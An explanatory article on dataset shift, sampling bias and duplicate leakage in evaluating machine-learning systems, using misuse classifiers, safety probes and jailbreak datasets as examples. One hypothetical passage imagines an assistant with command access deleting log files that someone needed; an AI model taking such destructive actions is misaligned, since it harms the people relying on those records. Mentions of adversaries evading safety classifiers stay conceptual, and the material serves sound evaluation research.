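# Dataset shift and sampling bias in evaluating whether learned systems generalise

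## What a test score shows about cases outside the test

Dataset shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a learned system and the cases on which people use it. A learned system, such as a spam filter, a classifier that reads medical scans or a large language model, is a program fitted to examples, with few or no hand-written rules. Its developers score it on a sample of cases, and other people then rely on that score for next month's email or for patients at another hospital. Sampling bias, which arises when some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter the data, is a common source of dataset shift. Survey researchers worried about this long before machine learning existed. They call the underlying question external validity, which *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on automated grading of AI output, defines as the extent to which findings generalise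 to different populations, settings and times.

A few terms come first. The *training set* holds the examples to which developers fit the system. The *test set* holds examples that they keep back and use only for scoring. Each example pairs an input x, such as an image or a conversation, with a label y, the correct answer. A *loss* ℓ is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is just the share of mistakes. For a system f and a test set of n examples, this average is the *empirical error*:

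R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The *expected error* is the average loss over a whole mix of cases, most of which nobody has labelled or even seen, with each case counting in proportion to its frequency. It depends on the mix, and two mixes matter here. The *sampled distribution*, Q, is the mix of cases from which the developers drew their data. The *deployment distribution*, P, is the mix of cases that the system meets in real use. Each has its own expected error:

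R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

R_P(f) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The two formulas use the same system and loss and differ only in their weights, but that difference can make a score worthless. In an anecdote from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had blood from patients but little from healthy men of the same age, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. Its score on Q would have been excellent, but almost useless for judging how well the test would work on older men who come to a clinic unsure whether they are ill.

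### What a random split estimates

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random share of their data. Each test example is a draw from Q, so its expected loss is R_Q(f) by definition, provided nobody used the example in building f. The average of n such losses has the same expectation. The test score is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of R_Q(f), meaning that over many repetitions of the draw, the scores would average out to R_Q(f).

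A single score still varies by chance, typically by about √(r(1 − r)/n), its standard error, where r is the true error rate and n is the number of test examples. If r is 3.8%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.2 points with 10,000.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together justify inferring a system's expected error from its empirical error. The test data must be independent of the system, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, but they usually require a larger sample.

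Independence weakens in practice because developers look at a test score, change the system and test again on the same examples. Recht and colleagues looked for this effect in 2019 using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that guided image-recognition research for a decade. They built a new test set by imitating the original collection procedure, and existing models were about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. But newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, whereas years of over-tuning to the old test set should have had the opposite effect. The team therefore attributed the drop to small, unintended differences in how they had gathered the pictures. If that is right, even a deliberate attempt to copy Q produced a noticeably different distribution, so similar-looking data are not enough to show that Q and P match.

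Q can mean something concrete, such as all the conversations in a particular archive, though textbooks often treat it as an abstract probability law that "generates" the data. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, deny that any such law exists where the data concern people, and show that the theory barely needs one. For a finite population of actual cases, the error on a large enough sample is close to the error on the whole population for the vast majority of possible samples.

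### From the sampled distribution to real use

The argument for the random split does not involve P, and the score has no bearing on P without some assumption that links P to Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with an absurd case in which, from tomorrow, all cats are labelled dogs and all dogs are labelled cats. The photographs look the same as before, so inspecting them would not reveal the change, but a classifier that was perfect before the swap would now get everything wrong.

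A large amount of data does not remove the need for assumptions. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered an evaluator who knows everything about Q, including the labels, and exactly which inputs occur in P. They proved that this evaluator still cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on P unless the assumptions about the shift, together with that knowledge, fix how the correct labels in P depend on the inputs. It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (the next section classifies the kinds).

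An invented example shows how much the link between the test and real use matters, even when labels do not change. A company runs a classifier that judges whether a conversation with its chatbot is an attempt at misuse. The classifier misjudges 2% of short conversations and 20% of long ones. Short conversations make up 90% of the test set but only 40% of real use.

Test set (Q): 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

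Real use (P): 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%

The test gives the right answer for Q. A test set ten times as large would make the 3.8% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 12.8%. Knowing the mix of conversations in real use helps, because anyone who knows that 60% of users' conversations are long can calculate the 12.8% from the test results. Importance weights extend this calculation to more complicated cases by weighting each test case by its frequency in P relative to Q.

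The calculation assumes, though, that long conversations in use are as hard for the classifier as those in the test. If users' long conversations run far longer than the test's, and the error on them is 35%, the overall error becomes 21.8%. If the developers had collected no long conversations at all, they would have seen an error of 2% and had no way of calculating the overall error in use.

A second classifier makes things worse for anyone who uses the test to choose between products.

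| Classifier | Error on short conversations | Error on long conversations | Error on the test set (Q) | Error in real use (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| B | 4% | 8% | 4.4% | 6.4% |

A scores higher on the test, but B makes half as many mistakes in use. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, call this a rank reversal and show that the make-up of a language-model benchmark along unmeasured dimensions can cause one. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that image classifiers kept roughly the same order on rebuilt and alternative datasets, even where their absolute scores fell sharply. Both findings can hold because a model that is better on every kind of case stays better under any mix of those kinds, whereas A and B each do better on a different kind of conversation.

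Safety systems can become less reliable as inputs get longer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade as a conversation grows. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Probes trained on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks failed to generalise to long ones. The team had used short inputs because training directly on long ones cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Knowing that its training data lacked long inputs, the team included them in the test.

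### Measures for detectors

An overall error rate does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms. For a detector, a *positive example* is a case of the thing to be detected, such as a harmful request, and everything else is a negative. *Recall* is the share of positives that the detector catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

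Most detectors, including probes, give each case a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises recall and usually the false positive rate. *AUC* does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Unlike the other measures, precision depends directly on *prevalence*, the share of positives in the mix. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Ordinary traffic would contain too few such cases for a sufficient test, so its staff selected more than 1,000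 difficult conversations that were likely to draw out bad answers. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of them, against 27% for the previous version. The company warned that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The comparison between versions is still informative, but the remaining 8% does not estimate how often real users in crisis get a bad answer.

How much a high score shows about new cases depends on how the data were split into training and test sets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on a pool of 18 public datasets to recognise malicious prompts. With random splits of the pool, a probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model reached an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing and trained on the rest, the AUC fell to 0.912. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so with random splits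 a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising each dataset's formatting. The lower figure is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar sources, though it too comes from public datasets rather than an actual product's traffic.

### The parts of a generalisation claim

The claim "the classifier generalises" is too vague to check. Höltgen and Williamson object that such claims do not specify the population to which the result should extend. A checkable claim specifies the system, the measured quantity, the population, the conditions and the period.

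The system means a particular version with particular settings, since a new threshold or an updated model can change every number. The measured quantity must also be specific. Binette and Reiter borrow the idea of an *estimand*, an exact description of what a study is trying to estimate, from clinical trials. Their version covers the metric, how it is averaged, the population and how the data are handled, including missing or inconsistent labels.

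Claims based on test scores most often overreach in the population they cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that universe, and some pairs of models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalised accuracy. Generalised accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so in the terms used here it is a fact about Q.

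Conditions include how people use the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that tests of a customer-facing application approximate real prompt formats, interaction styles and task difficulty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that in trials with human participants, results from people who know AI tools well may not hold for beginners.

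The period a sample covers is easy to overlook, but it can change predictions for individuals. Höltgen and Williamson predicted 2018 incomes from US census data, using models trained either on 2017 alone or on 2014 to 2017. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but for about 10% of people the two predictions differed by at least 10%, even though both training sets were reasonable samples of "the US population".

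For the misuse classifier, the evidence supports the claim that version 2, at its current threshold and reading each conversation once and in full, misjudges about 3.8% of the conversations that the company collected in March, 90% of which were short. To conclude that it will misjudge about 12.8% of users' conversations in June, the company must also assume that 60% of June's conversations will be long and that the error rate at each length will not change. It can check the first assumption against its traffic. Checking the second requires labels for some recent conversations, and if the company cannot get them, it should make the narrower claim about March's conversations. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend the same procedure for test scores in general: state the intended inference and its assumptions, look for evidence on both sides, and narrow the inference to fit.

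Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST research post, that some published results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting". The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a field for the use contexts, populations and deployment settings that a test represents poorly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, as the International Network's guidance notes.

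### Three faults in the data

A random split is made after the data are collected, so it cannot fix problems in the collection. Duplicated cases put copies or near copies of the same example on both sides of the split, so the system can score well by memorising. Skewed sampling over-represents some kinds of case, as with the short conversations above, or omits a kind altogether. With too few positive examples, the estimate is too coarse to use even for Q. If a test set contains 20 harmful requests, for example, one extra miss lowers the measured recall by five percentage points.

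## The kinds of shift and how biased selection produces them

The three faults affect different parts of the data. The part affected determines what a developer can still learn about real use from a test score, and what extra information they would need to learn the rest.

### Two ways to split a distribution

A distribution over inputs x and labels y splits into two factors, and there are two ways to do it:

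P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The bar means "given". In the first line, P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how often that input has each label. In the second line, P(y) is how common each class is and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs within a class. The sampled distribution Q splits in the same ways, so we can compare it with the deployment distribution P factor by factor.

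*Covariate shift* means that P(x) differs from Q(x) while P(y | x) equals Q(y | x). (In statistics, a covariate is an input.) Using a monitor trained on chat conversations to check a coding agent's logs is an example of covariate shift, if a reviewer would judge any given text the same way in both places.

*Label shift* means that P(y) differs from Q(y) while P(x | y) equals Q(x | y). Suppose half the requests in a test set are harmful, compared with one in a thousand in real use. This is label shift if the harmful requests in the test set resemble those in real use, and the harmless requests do too.

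In *concept shift*, the label for a given input changes, so P(y | x) differs from Q(y | x). In the pure case, the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, when a company starts to forbid advice on picking locks, a conversation containing that advice becomes a violation, though the same conversation used to be acceptable.

An invented example shows how the two ways of splitting interact. A company has labelled 1,000 conversations, 500 of them attempts at misuse. Weapons come up in 450 of the attempts and in 150 of the harmless conversations. The table compares these data with three versions of real use. In the first, weapons come up in only 10% of conversations. In the second, only 10% of conversations are attempts at misuse. In the third, the policy is looser, so half of the conversations about weapons count as misuse instead of three quarters.

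| | Sampled data (Q) | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that mention a weapon | 60% | 10% | 36% | 60% |
| Misuse among those that mention one | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Misuse among the rest | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Conversations that are misuse | 50% | 19% | 10% | 35% |
| Weapon mentions among misuse | 90% | 40% | 90% | 86% |
| Weapon mentions among harmless conversations | 30% | 3% | 30% | 46% |

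Under label shift, the probability that a conversation about weapons is an attempt at misuse falls from 75% to 25% because a larger share of users are harmless and some of them mention weapons. The definition of misuse and the way each group of users talks stay the same. Anyone who tracked only that probability would report a concept shift. It can change because a mention of a weapon does not determine the label. If the input did determine the label, P(y | x) would always be 0 or 1, a change in class frequencies could not alter it, and that change would count as both covariate shift and label shift.

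Covariate shift changes a classifier's error rate but leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged, whereas label shift can also change the best prediction. For example, a classifier might use a single measurement whose values cluster around −1.5 in one class and 1.5 in the other. If the classes are equally common and equally spread out, the best cut-off is 0. If the class with higher values grows to 80% of cases, the best cut-off moves down towards the rarer class, and a classifier that keeps a cut-off of 0 makes avoidable mistakes.

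### Whether the input causes the label

That last example comes from Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, who also suggest guessing which shift to expect by asking whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In credit-card fraud, they say, the user's behaviour (the input) determines whether there is fraud (the label), so they expect covariate shift. In medical diagnosis, the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the input), so label shift is more likely.

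Amos Storkey explains the reasoning in a chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). When a change in the world affects a variable, the way that variable produces its effects usually stays the same. A public smoking ban changes people's habits, but the risk of lung cancer for someone with given habits stays the same. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms, so a patient with a given cough is more likely to have the disease. A system that learned P(y | x) before the epidemic will therefore underestimate the risk, even if it was accurate in ordinary years.

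The rule is harder to apply to text, because the direction of causation can depend on what the label means. Consider a classifier that detects misuse in conversations. If the label stands for what the user intends, the intention causes the words, and a wave of malicious users should produce label shift. If the label is a reviewer's verdict after applying a written policy to the text, the text causes the label, and the same wave should look like covariate shift. A team therefore has to decide what its label means before it can apply the rule. Even the fraud example is debatable, since one could equally say that a thief's possession of the card causes the unusual purchases.

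The rule also assumes that the mechanism stays fixed, but adversaries have reason to change it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that in spam filtering and network intrusion an adversary can introduce any kind of shift. They set aside cases in which both factors change at once because they considered them rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases are probably not rare for a safety classifier that people are trying to evade. A new trick for disguising harmful requests changes how those requests look, P(x | y), and if it works, more people will try it, which changes P(y).

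Authors use these names loosely. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) credits the standard definition of covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. But Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one later paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), the opposite of the standard meaning, and another that gave two conflicting definitions. Their own definition allows the term only where the input causes the label. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift", and some authors use "concept drift" for any change at all. The closing summary by Moreno-Torres and colleagues also contains an error, since it says P(y | x) stays fixed under prior probability shift, while their definition says P(x | y) does.

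### A formula for selection

To put sampling bias into a formula, give every case in real use a tag s, with s = 1 if the case enters the data and s = 0 if it does not. The sampled distribution is then the deployment distribution among cases with s = 1, and Bayes' rule gives

Q(x, y) = P(x, y) · Pr(s = 1 | x, y) / Pr(s = 1)

The denominator is the share of all cases that enter the data. If 1% of all conversations enter the data but 5% of English ones do, English conversations are five times as frequent in Q as in P.

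Economists studied the problem first. Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (a 1977 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1979) considered wages, which a survey can record only for people who have jobs. Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (2004) restated the problem in machine learning terms, using the tag s and separating cases by what s depends on.

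Suppose first that selection depends on the input alone, so that Pr(s = 1 | x, y) = Pr(s = 1 | x). Adding up the formula over all labels gives the frequency of each input in the data:

Q(x) = P(x) · Pr(s = 1 | x) / Pr(s = 1)

Dividing the first formula by this one cancels the selection terms and leaves Q(y | x) = P(y | x). This is covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for each input does not.

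If selection depends on the label alone, the same steps with x and y exchanged give

Q(y) = P(y) · Pr(s = 1 | y) / Pr(s = 1)

and Q(x | y) = P(x | y), which is label shift. If it depends on neither, the selection terms cancel at once, Q equals P, and the only cost is a smaller sample. Statisticians who study missing data have their own names for these cases, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues added one for selection on the label.

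| Selection depends on | Result | Name in work on missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | No shift | Missing completely at random |
| Input only | Covariate shift | Missing at random |
| Label only | Label shift | Missing at random-class |
| Both | Any of the shifts, or several together | Missing not at random |

The term "missing at random" often misleads readers at first, because whether a case is missing can depend on its input. The term means only that, once the input is known, whether the case is missing doesn't depend on its label. "Sample selection bias" is also used inconsistently. Zadrozny uses it for selection on the input, which she considers the most important case in practice, whereas Storkey reserves it for selection that involves the label.

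Selection on the input can do little damage to training, depending on the classifier. Zadrozny took Adult, a public dataset of census records, and made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. She then measured the error of several kinds of classifier on the full, unbiased test set. For logistic regression, which models P(y | x) directly, the gap in error between biased and unbiased training shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent within each class, the error rose as the biased training set grew. For support vector machines, the gap did not close. Decision trees did well, although her analysis had suggested that they would do badly.

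With enough data, a learner that can represent the true P(y | x) will learn it no matter where the training data are concentrated, as long as every kind of input has some chance of being selected. A model that is too simple to represent it will fit the most common training inputs at the expense of the others. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data, where the best line depends on which part of the curve the points come from.

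Test scores are not protected in this way, as the misuse classifier showed with 3.8% on the test and 12.8% in use. Importance weights correct the score if the selection probabilities can be estimated, which requires no labels when selection depends only on the input. A bank, for example, keeps the applications it refused, so it can compare them with those it accepted to estimate how likely it was to accept each applicant.

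Selection can leave out cases that occur in deployment, but it cannot add new ones. In another chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Matthias Hein shows that a training distribution Q could have been selected from a deployment distribution P only if the ratio Q/P has an upper limit. The share of real cases that entered the data can be no larger than one divided by that limit. If some kind of prompt is 50 times as common in the test as in use, the test can be a selection of at most 2% of real use. If a test contains prompts that no user would ever write, such as the gibberish strings that optimisation programs produce to defeat a model's safeguards, selection from real use cannot explain them. Such prompts may still be worth testing, but no weighting can turn the result into an error rate for real users.

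### Selection on both input and label

When selection depends on input and label together, the first formula gives

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) · Pr(s = 1 | x, y) / Pr(s = 1 | x)

and the last factor no longer cancels. Suppose that half of the selected conversations of some type are harmful. Perhaps half of all such conversations are harmful and selection was fair. Or perhaps 10% are harmful, and the harmful ones were nine times as likely to enter the data. Both stories produce exactly the same data, so no amount of it will distinguish them.

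The startup that compared older patients with healthy students made this mistake. Age affected selection differently for the sick and the healthy. A healthy man of 65 could not be selected, but a sick one could.

User reports also bias AI safety data. They select on the label, because people report replies they find harmful, and on the input, because some people report far more readily than others and some topics alarm people more. A dataset of reported conversations is therefore poor evidence of how often a given kind of conversation goes wrong.

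Zadrozny concludes that nobody can learn the relation between input and label from such a sample unless further variables explain the selection and are recorded for every case, including the unselected ones. Heckman had shown how to use such information for wages, with one equation for the wage and another for whether a person works. If the unexplained part of the wage is correlated with the unexplained part of the decision to work, the average error in the wage equation is no longer zero among workers. It varies with the things that affect working, and leaving it out distorts the wage equation. Children might then appear to lower a mother's wage even if they have no effect on wages, because they affect which women take jobs.

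Heckman corrects for selection by estimating each person's chance of being selected, calculating the expected error from it, and adding that error to the wage equation as an extra variable. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors. The correction also works poorly unless something predicts selection without predicting the outcome, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out. For reported conversations, the prominence of the report button might be such a predictor, if the company varied it at random.

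Weaker information still gives a range for the true share. Suppose a team's reviewers labelled 60% of long conversations and found 10% of those harmful. The labelled conversations contribute 6 percentage points to the overall harmful share. The other 40% might all be harmless or all be harmful, so the true share lies between 6% and 46%. The economists Manski and Horowitz pioneered this reasoning, which needs no assumption about why reviewers skipped some conversations. Labelling more of the conversations narrows the range.

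A yes-or-no decision can also remain correct despite a selection bias that nobody can measure. Hein derives the exact condition, which is easiest to see in odds. If 95% of the selected conversations of some type are harmful, the odds in the data are 19 to 1. Most such conversations in real use are then harmful too, unless selection favoured the harmful ones by a factor of 19 or more. Close to an even split, a small bias is enough to reverse the decision. The result is useful for a classifier that only has to choose between blocking and allowing, but not for estimating the actual rate of harm.

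### The three faults in the formula

Duplication needs a small change to the formula, because the tag s lets a case enter once or not at all. Replace the selection probability by c(x, y), the expected number of times that a case enters, and the denominator by the average of c over real use:

Q(x, y) = P(x, y) · c(x, y) / Σ P(x, y) · c(x, y)

If collectors find the same jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model around its safeguards, on 40 different forums, it counts 40 times as much in the dataset as one they found once. This is a distortion unless users also paste it 40 times as often as the other. In that case the copies reflect its frequency in real use, and removing them would move Q away from P. Even then, the copies would not be 40 independent pieces of evidence.

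Skewed sampling selects on properties of the input x, as when developers take short texts or conversations in English because they are easy to get. This produces covariate shift as long as x includes whatever determined the selection. That condition may fail if the developers took conversations from a pilot with their own employees, because the text may not reveal who is an employee.

A shortage of positive examples is not itself a shift, because harmful cases are rare and a faithful sample of real use would have few of them. Developers introduce the shift when they enrich the data with more positives. For example, a team that keeps every harmful conversation and a random 1% of the harmless ones has selected on the label alone. Storkey treats this sort of balancing as a selection bias of known size, and known biases are easy to correct.

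In practice, a team must find the harmful conversations before it can keep them. Suppose it searches for suspicious keywords. If it keeps and labels everything the search returns, it has selected on the input and misses harmful conversations without the keywords. If it keeps only the harmful results and adds random harmless conversations from ordinary traffic, it has selected on both the input and the label. Conversations with a keyword will then be harmful far more often in Q than in P, and a classifier can score well by relearning the keyword list.

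### When the label is the model's own behaviour

So far y has been the correct answer about a case, but in a behavioural safety test it is what the model does. Here x is the conversation and its setting (the developer's instructions, the tools the model can use and the systems it can reach), and y records whether the model's reply or action is harmful. The input causes the label, so by the rule of Moreno-Torres and colleagues one should look for covariate shift first.

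In the simple case, only the prompts change. Real users raise different topics, write in different languages or have longer conversations than the testers did, but the model responds to any given conversation as it did in testing.

A change in tools or surroundings is easier to misread. Imagine an assistant that receives the request "clear out the old log files". If it can only write text, it explains how to do so. If it can run commands, it may delete records that somebody needed. Say that requests of this kind end in harm 0.1% of the time without the ability to delete files and 2% of the time with it. The company tested only without it, and in real use half the requests arrive with it. The rate of harm is then

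0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%

which is about ten times the test result. An evaluator who kept only the text of the requests would see the same words lead to harm more often, and would diagnose concept shift, as if the model had become worse. An evaluator who recorded the permissions would see a model that behaves as it always did and a mix of settings that has changed. That is covariate shift, though of a kind that reweighting cannot repair, because the test contained no case with permission to delete.

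Updating the model can change P(y | x) itself, because a new version can respond differently to the same conversation in the same setting. A fuller record of the input would not explain this difference.

Selection on y can also mislead because replies vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose that each prompt in a large pool draws a harmful reply on 20% of attempts. The testers collect the prompts that drew a harmful reply on the first attempt and use them to test a new version. If the new version is exactly as unsafe as the old one, it will fail on about 20% of them, and the testers will see an apparent fall from 100%. This effect is regression to the mean, which Storkey classes as a selection bias. The testers can avoid it by running the old version again on the same prompts and comparing its new failure rate with that of the new version.

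### The observed and unobserved parts of a shift

The log-file example depends on a variable that someone could have recorded but did not. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, generalise this by dividing a shift into an observable part, which a model can capture from the text, and an unobservable part, which it cannot. Some unobservable variables lie outside the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. Others are in the text, where a human reader could find them, but are lost when a model compresses the text into a list of numbers.

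Standard corrections for covariate shift use that list of numbers and assume that cases with the same numbers have the same distribution of outcomes in Q and in P. This assumption may fail for the information the model retains even if it holds for the full text and all the circumstances. The correction then adjusts only for the observed part of the shift, and the result does not show that the rest remains.

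Lin and colleagues tested a standard correction for differences in text, using MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and two sets of altered versions. The simple alterations change surface details such as the numbers, while the hard ones change the logic that a solution needs. The researchers applied the correction to the results of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the original problems to estimate how well it would do on the altered ones. The estimate was too high for both sets, and the gap was larger for the hard one. Several of the smaller language models used to compare the texts detected almost no difference between the original problems and the hard versions, so a correction based on one of them would barely change the estimate.

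Familiarity may also explain part of the gap. Lin and colleagues expected that GPT-4.1 had seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones, which would raise its score on the originals. Whether a model has seen a problem before is itself an unobserved variable, because it can't be determined from the problem's wording. The experiment therefore shows that adjusting for visible differences was not enough, but not how much of the shortfall came from harder logic and how much from lost familiarity.

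The unobserved part is not always large. Lin and colleagues also trained models that assumed hidden variables of different strengths, on a scale where 0 means none, to find which strength gave the best results on the new data. The best value was about 0.8 for sentences that readers had rated as positive or negative, where the two groups of data differed in what the writer had intended to convey. It was about 0.06 for hate speech, where the models were trained on comments from Reddit and tested on comments from Gab, another social network. Either the text already reflected most of the differences between the two sites, or the sites did not differ much, which is plausible because the Reddit comments came from forums with users similar to Gab's.

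Safety tests have hidden variables of both sorts. A question about lethal doses reads the same from a nurse as from someone planning suicide, but whether the answer does harm depends on who asked. If a product attracts more people in crisis than the testers allowed for, the rate of harm rises while the distribution of texts stays the same, so comparing texts will not reveal the change. Developers can observe some of these variables, such as an agent's permissions, by logging them. They usually cannot observe a user's purpose, and can learn its effect only by following up on what happened after some of the conversations.

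## Duplicated and closely related examples

Copies of an example in both the training and test sets raise the score because the system can answer from memory. If the training set contains many copies of one example, the system learns to do well on that example at the expense of others, even if none of the copies are in the test set. If the copies are all in the test set, it contains fewer distinct cases, so the score is less precise than expected for a test set of that size. *Near-duplicates*, examples so similar to others that they add little new information, cause the same problems and are harder to find.

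### Copies on both sides of the split

Researchers speak of *leakage* when information about the test cases reaches the system in training. Suppose that 30% of test cases have near-copies in the training set. The system gets 99% of those right and 70% of the rest, so the reported score is

0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 70% = 78.7%

The system's accuracy on the full test set is 8.7 points higher than its accuracy on new cases. This excess is the share of copied cases (30%) times the gap in accuracy between copied and new cases (29 points). A test set with many copies can therefore still give a nearly correct estimate of accuracy on new cases, if the system is almost as accurate on them as on the copies.

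The UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets of ordered measurements such as heart traces and electricity use, contains both duplicated and closely related examples. Researchers have compared classifiers on it for years. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced each dataset to its origin and found that 41 of the 128 test sets are not independent of their training sets. In 17 of them, at least one test series is identical to a training series. The other 24 have no exact copies, but in nearly all of them the split mishandles recordings that share a source, such as the same person. Another 65 datasets lack the records needed to check, so 41 is a minimum. The count of exact copies is more reliable than the judgements about shared sources because it comes from a script that compared the files.

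The team also reported the MiniRocket classifier's results on copied test cases and on the rest. The last column below combines the two.

| Dataset | Test cases copied from training | Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 16.4% | 99.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Worms | 13.0% | 100% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| PowerCons | 37.2% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 36.5% | 75.2% | 74.2% |

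PowerCons has the most copies, but its score is barely inflated. In ElectricDevices the copies lower the score, because some have conflicting labels and no classifier can get them all right. The gap in accuracy between copied cases and the rest may overstate the role of memorisation, since some copied cases might be easy anyway. A cleaner test is to delete the copies from the training set and retrain. When Swelam and colleagues did this, MiniRocket's accuracy fell on several datasets.

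A model tends to score higher on test examples that resemble its training examples, and exact copies are the extreme case. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, studied 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They trained a small neural network to predict how strongly each peptide inhibits the bacterium *E. coli*, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual strength. With a random split, the correlation was 0.664. Within one such split, it was 0.729 for the 1,494 test peptides that matched a training peptide in at least 80% of their sequence, and 0.498 for the 231 that matched none in more than 50%. Part of that difference could come from a different spread of strengths in the two groups, because correlation depends on spread. But when the team made new splits that kept similar peptides on the same side, the correlation was 0.505, close to the figure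 for the 231 dissimilar peptides.

The choice of split also changed which model scored higher. The neural network beat a simple linear model by 0.664 to 0.599 with random splits, but scored slightly lower (0.505 against 0.516) when the splits kept similar peptides together. A developer relying on random splits would have chosen the network for an advantage that disappears on unfamiliar peptides.

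Leakage can also prevent a benchmark from distinguishing a sophisticated method from a crude one. LIT-PCBA is a drug-discovery benchmark in which a system ranks molecules by how likely they are to act on a given protein. Treating molecules as identical if they differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training sets and the validation sets, which researchers use for the final test. For one protein, they also found 323 pairs of closely similar active molecules with one molecule in the training set and the other in the validation set.

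They then tried a method that involves no learning and scores each molecule by its similarity to the nearest active molecule in the training set. The usual measure is how many times more active molecules appear in the top 1% of the ranking than in a random 1%. The median across the 15 test collections was 4.15 for this method and for each of two recent neural networks that encode a molecule's three-dimensional shape.

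That tie is weaker evidence than it seems. All three medians come from the same protein, for which each method ranked only one of 24 active molecules in its top 1%, and Huang and colleagues list no closely similar pairs for that protein. The look-up method's mean is 4.35, below the networks' 4.66 and 5.21. Still, if a look-up comes this close to purpose-built networks, a high score on the benchmark is poor evidence that a network can find new kinds of drug.

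### Repeated examples in the training set

Training usually minimises the average loss, so repeated examples have more influence. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 jailbreaks, of which 400 are copies of one template. One candidate classifier catches every copy of the template and half of the other jailbreaks, so it catches 70% of the training set. Another misses every copy of the template but catches 65% of the others, which is 39% of the training set. Training will favour the first candidate. But if the template makes up 1% of jailbreaks in real use, the first candidate catches 50.5% of them and the second catches 64.4%.

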